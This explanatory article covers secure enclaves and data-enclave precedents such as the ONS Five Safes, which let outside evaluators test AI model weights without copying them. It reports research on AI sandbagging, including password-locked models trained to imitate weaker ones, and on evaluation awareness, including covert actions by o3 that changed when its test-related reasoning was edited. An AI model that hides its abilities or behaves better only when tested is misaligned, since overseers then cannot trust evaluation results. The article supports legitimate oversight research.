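# Secure enclaves for outside access to AI model weights

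## Why outsiders need the weights, and what an enclave promises

A secure enclave for AI model access is an environment in which people outside an AI company can run computations on the company's model but cannot take a copy of it. The enclave can be a guarded room, a processor that encrypts its own memory, or a cryptographic protocol. It protects the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that the computer uses to answer every prompt. A large language model has billions of them, stored in a file. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the company, train away its safeguards, and pass it on.

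Developers have financial and security reasons to guard model weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that training a leading commercial model costs tens of millions of dollars. It also points to a growing number of statements in which companies and government bodies treat the theft of weights as a matter of national security.

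Outside evaluators, the people or organizations that test a model without working for its developer, usually get roughly the same access as paying customers. They send prompts through an interface (an API) and get answers back. Some of the most informative safety tests need more access than this.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its names for the degrees of access from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator writes inputs and studies outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each candidate next word, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers computed between prompt and answer. White-box access gives the evaluator everything: the weights, all the activations, the gradients (which show how the output would change if an input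 or a weight changed slightly), and the freedom to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples the evaluator chooses.

To these they added "de facto white-box" access, under which the evaluator can run any white-box procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their table of which access supports which test, de facto white-box access supports every test that full white-box access does, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning, and rules out only copying. If that is right, the developer's and the evaluator's interests need not conflict, and the question is whether anyone can build a system that provides such access.

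The labels are not applied consistently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues' table excludes it from that category. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an API. To interpret "grey-box access" in an evaluation report, a reader needs the list of what the evaluator could do.

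### What outputs can hide

Take activation probing first. Researchers look for a direction inside the model, a list of numbers $v$, that separates two contrasting sets of prompts, say prompts that are plainly tests and prompts that plainly are not. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lays out how to use such a direction on a new prompt. One runs the prompt through the model once and records the hidden state $h_t$ at a chosen layer for each of the $T$ tokens (word fragments) in the prompt. One then takes the dot product of each hidden state with $v$ and averages:

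$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\cdot v$$

The result is one score per prompt. To test the score, the researchers check how well it separates the two kinds of prompt in a dataset unlike the one that produced $v$. They repeat this at every layer to find where the score separates them best. All of these steps require the $h_t$, which an interface that returns only text does not supply.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box tester who wants to show that a model does not pander to conservatives or liberals can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With white-box access, the tester can check whether any classifier can tell from the model's internal state which sort of user it is talking to. If none can, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, which is better evidence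 than any number of transcripts.

Steering uses the same kind of direction to intervene on the model. The experimenter adds $v$ to the hidden states, or subtracts it, while the model is running, and observes how its behaviour changes. One of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release) describes running behavioural audits, deception tests and a set of biology questions while inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested.

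Fine-tuning can bring back an ability that a model has but does not show. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to detect "sandbagging", their word for a model concealing what it can do. They ran it at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Some did badly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The rest were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

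The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one real sandbagger. The outputs didn't reveal the sandbagging because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one model, but double negatives also triggered them. The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest ones as well, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

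These results give mixed support to the idea that access to a model's internals can settle whether it is hiding abilities. Fine-tuning removed the concealment very well but detected it only fairly well. The final game also used only one base model (Llama 3.3 70B), and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities without being deliberately trained to. Still, an ordinary API doesn't offer any of the tools that helped.

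### The case for deeper access

When Casper and colleagues wrote at the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, been black-box with some documentation attached. Their main argument is that queries can reveal a failure but can never show that none exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Examining the model's mechanism can at least provide evidence that a failure is absent. As a further argument against relying on black-box access, they note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who computed them with white-box methods on open models and then transferred them.

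There is also a decent argument for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum, without claiming that it is always enough. Black-box tests work on any system regardless of its internals, and their results reflect how the system would behave in practice, whereas customers don't use the versions that testers steer or fine-tune.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) disputes that faithfulness. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The paper is about evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Recent models can often do this, and may behave better in the test. If they do, a black-box result reflects only how the model behaves when it is being tested.

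Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted passages of the model's written reasoning in which it speculated about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing the reasoning may change more than the model's belief about being tested, but this is less of a concern because the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect evaluation awareness. By Apollo's account, Anthropic's probes of its Claude Mythos Preview model found unverbalized evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalized awareness.

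Those last figures are a developer's measurements of its own model. Nobody outside could have made them through an API, which is Apollo's point. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have raw reasoning traces, activations, fine-tuning access, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer steers its model during its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do so too. Apollo evaluates models for the big developers and would itself use the access it is asking for. Not all of this requires having the weights. The o3 experiment needed only permission to edit reasoning text.

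The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but it doesn't specify what each involves. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the ones below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with reasoning traces, variants trained without refusals, and safety filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning on own data, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, custom training objectives, full access to filters |
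| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safety measures | Adds evaluation methods and tool configurations | Adds dataset breakdowns, full internal reports, adversarial prompt sets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

In practice, outside evaluators have had less access than even the first column describes. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access (the third column) on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the same month, calls access to internals "currently highly limited".

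Apollo agrees with Charnock and colleagues on the direction but not on what counts as the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond it, while Apollo wants official guidelines to include at least activations. If a regulator sided with Apollo, much of the experimental tier would become the norm.

### The evaluator's secrets

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluator has secrets, as the model's owner does. Let $P_M$ be the information the owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information the evaluator requires from the owner. If $P_M\cap R_E$ is not empty, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private, and there is a privacy problem. Let $P_E$ be the information the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information the owner requires from the evaluator. If $P_E\cap R_M$ is not empty either, the problem is mutual.

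The first overlap consists of weights and activations. The second is less obvious because the developer doesn't really need the evaluator's test questions. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and maintaining its own security. The simplest way to get that assurance is to monitor the evaluator's work, which exposes the questions to the developer.

Evaluators keep their questions secret because a test stops measuring anything if its questions end up in a later model's training data. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be hazardous in themselves. Some developers promise to keep no logs, but an evaluator has little means of checking. A developer could also change how a model behaves during a test, as Volkswagen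 did with cars that recognised the official emissions test from steering position, speed and similar cues, and ran cleaner for its duration. An AI developer would not need such a detection system, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Bucknall and colleagues address the objection that tests are worse when evaluators keep their methods secret from the developer. After one outside audit, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour had they known the method in advance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by giving the evaluator more access and information, and that independence is worth having even if the evaluator must rediscover some of what the developer already knows. That seems right in principle, but an evaluator who has the model for a week has little time for rediscovery.

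### A vocabulary for the bargain

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) discuss sensitive information in general, from medical records to ballots. They attribute most of the difficulty of sharing it to the "copy problem", which is that once you give someone information, you have no technical means to limit what they do with it. Structured transparency, their term for arrangements that allow information to be used only for an agreed purpose, has five parts.

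*Input privacy* means somebody can process information without seeing it, as a postal service does when it carries a sealed envelope. *Output privacy* means whoever receives the result cannot work out the inputs from it. For example, a health agency can follow the spread of a disease through statistics with enough random noise to hide any one patient. *Input verification* shows that the inputs have the properties claimed for them, as when a customer proves she is old enough to enter a bar without showing the address on her driving licence. *Output verification* shows that the agreed computation took place, so an auditor could confirm the result of a fairness test on a credit-scoring algorithm without reading the algorithm. *Flow governance* determines who can change the rules, as with a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys.

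All five apply to model evaluation. For input privacy, the weights should stay hidden from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. For output privacy, neither should be recoverable from the scores. The model tested should be the one the developer sells, and the scores should come from that model and those questions. Neither side should be able to change the procedure alone. A hardware enclave provides input privacy and much of the verification, but not output privacy.

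### How a hardware enclave works

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts and isolates even from the machine's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains it using the example of a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company they don't trust. The company could read the customer's data, or run a different program and send back false results. The enclave addresses both risks in a fixed sequence of steps.

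1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh encryption key and uses it on everything the enclave holds in memory. No software can read the key out, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. By design, an operator who opens the machine and inspects the memory finds only scrambled data.
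3. As the software loads, from firmware through operating system to application, each layer takes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. This step is called measurement.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprints. This is the attestation. The enclave also puts into the report a public key it has just generated, which ties the encrypted line that users will open to this particular enclave.
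5. Each party checks the report for itself. Does the signature lead back to the manufacturer? Does the report contain the random number the party has just supplied, which rules out the replay of an old one? Do the fingerprints match the expected values?
6. If everything matches, each party sends its secret down the encrypted line: the developer its weights, the evaluator its questions.

The fifth step is harder than it seems. A fingerprint shows that the enclave is running some fixed software, but to know which software, one has to be able to build it from published source code and get an identical fingerprint. Even then, the lowest layers (the processor's microcode and security firmware) are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer, Intel or AMD. All the hardware and software that must be sound for the guarantee to hold is called the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any layer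 can defeat the protections in the others.

*Double Blind Evals* claims that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat the customer, provided the secrets burned into the chip stay secret. It does not call the result trustless.

An enclave can serve two suspicious customers as well as one. In an old puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will disclose a bank balance. To solve it, one of them starts an enclave running a short public program that takes two numbers, prints the name attached to the larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation, upload their balances and read the name. Replacing the balances with model weights and test questions gives a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

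### Three kinds of lock

The oldest option is a guarded room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting evaluators there so they could work on the weights directly, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. This option gives researchers the most freedom, but the weights' security depends on guards and non-disclosure agreements. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether such agreements would bind visitors as firmly as employees, though they note that employees may be the greater risk for know-how, since rival firms keep hiring them. If the test runs on the developer's machines, the room does not protect the evaluator's secrets. Beers and Toner (2025) also observe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that approaches relying on secure facilities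 and lengthy legal agreements do not scale easily.

Trusted hardware lets the evaluator work remotely and protects both parties' secrets, but both have to trust a chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues (2026) say the hardware slows computation by less than 5%, but the figure comes from a blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

Cryptography alone would remove the need to trust the manufacturer. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and in secure multi-party computation several machines work out a result together without seeing each other's inputs. In theory either can carry out any computation, but both are slow. Trask and colleagues (2020) write that homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but sends many messages over the network. The field has advanced since then,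 but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought that privacy-preserving tools as a group, enclaves included, would probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. For a model with billions of weights, hardware is the option that looks practical now.

Encryption keeps the machine's owner out of the enclave, and attestation lets each party verify which program is running inside, but neither restricts what that program does with the secrets it receives. If both parties approve a program that copies the weights to an outside server, the chip will sign a genuine report for it, and the weights will be copied out. The code doesn't have to be malicious, either. Casper and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking research output, the product of a layer's weights and its input activations, may be enough to reconstruct the weights.

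## Data enclaves and the Five Safes: the precedent from official statistics

Statistics offices have worked for more than twenty years on ways to let outsiders compute on data they may not take away. The data are records with one row per person or firm, such as school results, earnings and company accounts. Researchers need these records because published tables are too coarse for most questions about cause and effect. The offices usually provide access through a data enclave, a controlled physical or remote facility where approved researchers analyse the records and take away only results that somebody has checked. In Britain, a data enclave is commonly called a trusted research environment.

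The main example is the Secure Research Service of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which dates from 2004. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), a report by the service's funding partner, says that the service has 142 datasets and over 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,900 are active at any time. In July 2026 ONS counted 868 current projects and 254 new ones in the previous twelve months. No AI company gives outsiders access to the internals of a closed model on a comparable scale.

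### The five questions

The framework behind the service goes back to a proposal that ONS's board received in 2003, according to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. The proposal split the management of confidential data into four parts, ONS had added a fifth by 2008, and a New Zealand researcher later suggested the name "Five Safes". Each "safe" is a question:

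- Safe projects: is this a lawful and ethical use of the data, and who benefits from it?
- Safe people: do the users have the skills to handle the data, and will they follow procedures?
- Safe settings: how far do the building and the computer system prevent misuse, and would they catch a mistake?
- Safe outputs: could the published results give away something about an individual?
- Safe data: is there enough detail for the project, and is there more than it needs?

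Green and Ritchie treat the Five Safes as adjustable controls. A statistics office can relax one if it tightens another, and they show this with three ways of releasing the same dataset.

| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data on the internet | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: a licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
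| Secure facility | High: human review of the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: manual review of all outputs | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, object to the framework's use of the word "safe". An office could guarantee safety only by admitting no users or deleting its data. Short of that, safety is a matter of degree, and nobody has defined the scale. Some intelligence agency staff betray their employers despite expensive vetting. People may also misuse data out of curiosity, for example by looking up a neighbour or a partner, if they think they are unlikely to be caught.

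Green and Ritchie call this a straw man, since "safe" was never meant as an absolute standard in the framework. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton had already tried to correct that reading in *Five Safes* (2016). Their reply is fair, but it doesn't answer two other complaints by Culnane and colleagues, who say that the framework gives no preference to strong technical measures, such as cryptography, over paperwork, and that it assesses risk once, although the risk changes over time. The framework also can't prevent people from applying it badly. Green and Ritchie themselves mention a government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", which they consider meaningless.

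### One researcher's path

A health economist at a British university who wants to know whether a minimum price for alcohol saves lives first needs accreditation. ONS asks for a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. She takes a free course on data security, the Five Safes and disclosure control, passes an assessment, and signs a confidentiality declaration. Her name goes on a public register, and the accreditation lasts five years. A colleague who doesn't yet qualify can get provisional accreditation for three years under a supervisor from the same organisation, who accepts responsibility for any breach.

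Meanwhile, she applies for approval of her project. ONS estimates that this takes roughly ten weeks, or longer if the work is complex or a data owner has to agree. Reviewers check that the application is complete and the research feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project. If she wants to bring in her own data, she has to list and justify every variable.

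Where she may work depends on the most restrictive dataset in her project. For the strictest datasets, she has to travel to a safe room or to a SafePod, a small self-contained secure room, usually at a university. ONS has two safe rooms, in Hampshire and South Wales, open on weekdays from nine to four. For other datasets, she can work from her university office or even from home, if the university has met ONS's security standards. ONS never allows access from abroad, allows phones only for login codes, restricts home access to one registered address, and monitors the service continuously.

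When she has her results, which may be very small, she asks ONS to clear them for release. ONS's user newsletter, *Service updates*, featured a study of this question in November 2023. The researchers estimated that Scotland's minimum price, introduced in 2018, cut deaths wholly attributable to alcohol by 13.4%, or 156 a year.

In the ONS service, the economist can open the records on her screen. With OpenSAFELY, the University of Oxford's platform for English health records, she sends code to the data instead. According to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper describing the platform, it runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply family doctors' record systems, and covers more than 99% of England's population. The results still need checking, and the platform's makers devoted three parts of a four-part series on its safeguards to outputs. The series begins with the Bennett Institute's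 *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023).

### Checking what leaves

A results table can identify someone without naming them. If it shows one person in a village with a rare disease, the neighbours may know who that is. In *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) describe the usual tests for this risk and SACRO, the software they built to apply them.

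The simplest test is a minimum count. By default, SACRO flags any cell of a table with fewer than ten contributors. Counting isn't enough when one contributor is much larger than the rest, so there are also dominance rules. Order the $N$ values behind a cell from the largest, $x_1$, to the smallest, $x_N$. With SACRO's default settings, the cell passes if

$$x_1+x_2<0.9\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=4}^{N}x_i\ge 0.1\,x_1 .$$

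The first condition limits the share of the two largest contributors. The second requires the smaller contributors' combined total to be large enough to hide the largest contributor's value. A cell might give the total turnover of twelve firms as £100 million, with the two largest accounting for £60 million and £34 million. It passes the count rule because it has more than ten firms, but it fails both dominance rules. The second-largest firm can subtract its own £34 million from the total and learn that the largest turned over at most £66 million, which is within 10% of the true figure.

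SACRO applies different tests to other statistics. It does not report the maximum or minimum of a subgroup, because that value belongs to a particular person or firm. For a regression, it checks that there are at least ten more observations than fitted coefficients, because otherwise the model may do little more than restate the data. Writing a separate rule for every statistic would be impractical, so statisticians have grouped statistics with similar risks into 14 families. Regression coefficients count as safe, for instance, while frequency tables, medians and means do not.

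Hard limits still lead to wrong decisions, as Preen and colleagues show with tables that contain zeros. A table showing that nobody in a region earned more than some amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, while one showing that nobody born without a certain organ developed cancer of it reveals nothing. For this reason, many enclaves now treat the limits as rules of thumb. A researcher who wants an exception has to show the checker, who makes the decision, that the output discloses nothing sensitive, that it matters, and that the case is exceptional.

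SACRO runs at the researcher's end of this process. The researcher types the usual command with a short prefix, and the software runs the analysis, applies the tests and reports which cells failed and why. The researcher can then suppress those cells or request an exception, which the software logs for a human checker to consider. A "pass" means only that the output met a minimum standard. SACRO does not catch differencing, where someone subtracts one harmless table from another and is left with a single person's data. Catching it would require comparing each output with all the others, and Preen and colleagues say the rules for such comparisons are often unclear.

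People therefore remain involved in output checking. *Operations in Output checking* summarises guidelines from a March 2024 workshop with participants from over 15 organisations. The guidelines recommend that two people check statistics, one after the other, while one person is enough for code. Checkers should look for disclosure and not assess the quality of the research. The guidelines also sort requests by how much human attention they need. Software can handle routine requests, while an experienced statistician handles unusual ones and works out a procedure for similar requests in the future.

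One alternative, DataSHIELD, removes the human check. This system for analysing records held at several sites gives researchers a restricted set of commands and never shows them the data. Preen and colleagues note that some of its built-in rules differ from standard practice, for instance by allowing minimum and maximum values.

### Delay, and what operators have done about it

Checking outputs takes staff, and the wait is the best-documented complaint. ONS used to advertise clearance within five working days. In 2023 an issue of ONS's *Service updates* advised users to allow at least ten, because demand was high and resources were limited. By November the average was closer to fifteen. If a checker blocks a request, the wait starts again. Preen and colleagues quote a finding by DARE UK, a national programme for research data infrastructure, that a shortage of output checkers is a barrier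 to expanding trusted research environments.

In June 2024, ONS moved to a single level of output clearance to speed up clearance, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). In 2025, it replaced the application system. ONS's *The Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service (PASS)* reports that approval times improved significantly afterwards, but attributes this partly to a fall in applications, so it is unclear how much the new system helped.

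Software and computing capacity are scarcer inside an enclave than outside. ONS tells project coordinators to minimise storage and optimise their code. It planned to move researchers from the Secure Research Service (SRS) to a new platform, the Integrated Data Service. In late 2023 it was still discussing how to meet users' needs on that platform with the developers of Stata, a statistics package many researchers use. ONS has since announced, in *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*, that the new platform is closed to applications for external research, and has promised to keep the SRS running indefinitely.

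### Trained models at the exit

Researchers already want to take model weights out of data enclaves. A researcher who trains a model on hospital records may want to publish it so that others can reproduce her results. But a trained model can retain traces of individual records, and the usual tests don't check for this. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that existing guidelines did not satisfactorily cover such requests. In *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 operators, 16 of them British, and found a shortage of both tools and understanding.

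A British project called GRAIMATTER drew up recommendations for such releases in 2022. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, software that addresses the problem both before and after training. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts records into groups called leaves, and a common software library lets a leaf contain a single record by default, like a table cell with a count of one. An enclave can set a higher minimum, which the software will enforce.

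After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model. One attack tries to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Another takes a record with one value missing, say a diagnosis, tries every possible value, and guesses the one that makes the model most confident. A good model will help with such guesses even for strangers, simply because it has learned something true about the world. So the software compares two groups:

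$$\mathrm{ARR}(a)=\frac{\text{share of training records for which the attack recovers } a}{\text{share of unseen records for which the attack recovers } a}$$

Here $a$ is the missing attribute. A ratio above 1 means the model leaks information about the people in its training data. Smith and colleagues also give the simulated attacker unrealistic advantages, such as knowing exactly which records were used in training. They do this to estimate an upper bound on the damage, since nobody can control what attacks people will invent once a model is released. This at least responds to Culnane and colleagues' complaint about one-off risk assessments.

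ONS has chosen a blunter solution. Researchers may use machine learning in the Secure Research Service if the outputs are only tables, charts, reports or code. They may not take model files out or bring any in.

### Weights in place of records

When an enclave holds an AI company's weights instead of statistical records, safe settings and safe people carry over with modest changes, and safe projects carries over once someone solves a secrecy problem. Safe data does not carry over, and safe outputs does so only as a principle, because most of its rules are useless for weights.

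A statistical office can make its records less detailed by dropping birth dates, merging villages into counties or releasing only a sample. Green and Ritchie report Ritchie's suggestion that the level of detail should be settled last, adjusted to fit whatever the other four controls allow. A developer can't do this with weights. Rounding them slightly leaves a model that works about as well and is about as worth stealing. Degrading them enough to make theft pointless would leave the evaluator testing a different model.

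This weakens the analogy less than it seems to. Green and Ritchie allow for cases where the level of detail is fixed in advance and the other controls have to adjust. The secure facility in their table also alters its data very little and relies on the other controls. Still, removing names gives some protection, because someone who stole a row from the Secure Research Service would have to work out whom it described, while a stolen weight file is ready to run.

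A leak of weights also harms different parties than a leak of records. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) translates the framework into contextual integrity, a theory that describes any flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type and conditions of transmission. With records, the sender is the statistical office and the subjects are the people described, who suffer if the records leak. Weights have no subject in that sense. The developer is the sender and the first to be harmed by a leak, although the public may suffer too if a thief strips out the model's safeguards.

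Disclosing a single row of data can harm someone, so checkers examine tables cell by cell. A few thousand of a model's many billions of weights are worth very little without the rest. The main risk for a weight enclave is therefore the total amount of weight data that leaves, across all outputs and all researchers. The closest problem in official statistics is differencing, the one risk that SACRO doesn't cover.

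Training, accreditation and a public register would suit AI evaluators well enough. But ONS's model is better at preventing mistakes and idle curiosity than at stopping a foreign intelligence service, and Culnane and colleagues' point about vetted staff is more serious when one successful theft yields all of a model's weights. A developer would also want to know how often the arrangement has failed, but the figures ONS publishes each quarter cover projects rather than breaches.

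The "safe projects" check is hard to apply to AI evaluation because of what the application must disclose. ONS asks for full details of a project's aims and methods, and the data owner sometimes has to approve it. An AI evaluator who gave the developer that much detail would reveal the test questions she wants to keep secret, and a developer with a veto could refuse tests it expected its model to fail. Someone other than the developer would have to review the application, and who that is depends partly on who runs the facility.

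The process is also too slow for model evaluations. Project approval takes ten weeks, more than twice the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues want as a minimum for an evaluation, and output clearance at the 2023 pace would take 15 of those 20 days. Five-year accreditation helps, because evaluators can get it before the model exists. Project approval would also need to be available in advance, perhaps as standing permission for a class of tests.

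Locked rooms, isolated machines and monitoring carry over most directly, because they don't depend on what the protected file contains. But monitoring raises the secrecy problem again if the developer does it.

That leaves outputs. Some of what an evaluator wants to take away looks like ordinary statistics, such as a table of test scores or the accuracy of a probe at each layer, and two people could check it in an afternoon. But people can't check a model's raw internals by reading them. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, represents each token as 8,192 numbers at each of 80 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers. A minimum count of ten is also meaningless here, because the numbers don't describe people. The ban on model files can't always apply either, because a facility for studying a model will sometimes have to let researchers bring in small models of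 their own, such as probes, and take them out again.

SACRO-ML is the more useful precedent for these outputs, even though it protects the records used to train a model and would allow the weights to be released. It attacks a proposed output before release, gives the attacker every advantage, and measures how much of the secret the attack recovers. A weight enclave could do the same with the weights as the secret, but it would need its own attacks and its own limit on acceptable leakage.

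## The 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (which became the AI Security Institute in 2025) and Anthropic tried a procedure in which the owners of the model and of the test questions both read and approve the evaluator's code before a hardware enclave runs it. At ONS, by contrast, output checkers look at results after a researcher's code has run. In the trial, Anthropic acted as the developer and the Institute as the evaluator. OpenMined, a non-profit, provided PySyft, its free software for running code on data that the code's author cannot see.

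In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues (2024) write that the trial was, to their knowledge, the first practical test across two organisations of the enclave in NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI. Neither organisation put anything secret into the enclave. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, instead of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of confidential questions. The trial could therefore show whether the procedure works from start to finish, but not whether either organisation would trust it with something valuable.

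### Origins in social media research

OpenMined had already tried a simpler version with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies formed after a 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. In pilots that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers used PySyft to query logs of user activity on Dailymotion and LinkedIn, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website. Without seeing the raw logs, they found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, as OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports.

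In those pilots, each platform only had to protect its own data from the researchers. In an evaluation with private test questions, the model's owner and the questions' owner need protection from each other. They could give both assets to an intermediary, but OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023) argues that suitable ones are hard to find. An organisation that knows both owners' fields well enough to guard their assets probably works in those fields, so it may have a conflict of interest. OpenMined proposed an enclave instead, with software that gives each owner a veto over any use of its assets. Later that year, OpenMined announced a partnership with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government team that became the institute.

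### The machines

Anthropic and the institute each provided a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that one system manages together. Each cluster needed only two machines, 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Both clusters ran their own "Datasite", PySyft's server for storing sensitive assets and handling requests to use them.

The enclave was on a separate machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It consisted of a confidential container (a sealed package of software) running on an AMD processor with an H100 attached. The processor encrypted the virtual machine's memory using AMD's SEV-SNP technology. PySyft also ran inside the container. To connect the three sites, the parties had to change their firewall rules to allow traffic from one another, and both had to approve each connection.

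Trask and colleagues say that either party, or an outside company, could host the enclave, because attestation means nobody has to trust the host. In the trial, Microsoft hosted the enclave and ran one of the two services that checked the attestation, while NVIDIA ran the other. Anyone can run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever does. The trial didn't test whether the parties could do without trusting the cloud company, though this hardly mattered because the files were public.

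### From mock assets to a result

The evaluation followed a fixed sequence:

1. *Inspect the mock assets.* Beside each asset, its owner put a mock version with the same attributes and interface but entirely made-up contents. A researcher from either organisation could look at the mocks to learn what the dataset contained and how to call the model.
2. *Write the code.* The researcher wrote an evaluation in Python and tried it on the mocks. PySyft allowed any outside package, but the trial covered only inference, which means giving the model inputs and collecting its outputs.
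3. *Submit it with policies.* The researcher attached rules on what could go into the computation (input policies), what could come out (output policies) and how it could run (runtime policies).
4. *Review and sign.* Staff on each side independently read the code and the policies. They could also check the enclave's attestation for themselves. They then signed all the code that would run, without seeing the other side's weights or questions. A shared log let them verify every action in the project.
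5. *Execute.* The researcher started the job, both Datasites sent their assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the enclave ran the code.
6. *Return the result.* Only the researcher who had started the job received it.
7. *Shut down.* The enclave deleted whatever remained and closed.

OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes a standard input policy called ExactMatch, which ties code to one named asset, so that nobody can get approval to run it on one dataset and then run it on another. A common output policy lets the code run only once, since an owner who is happy to release one small output may not want to release a thousand. Owners can write stricter policies, such as one that releases only aggregate results, but PySyft doesn't supply these by default.

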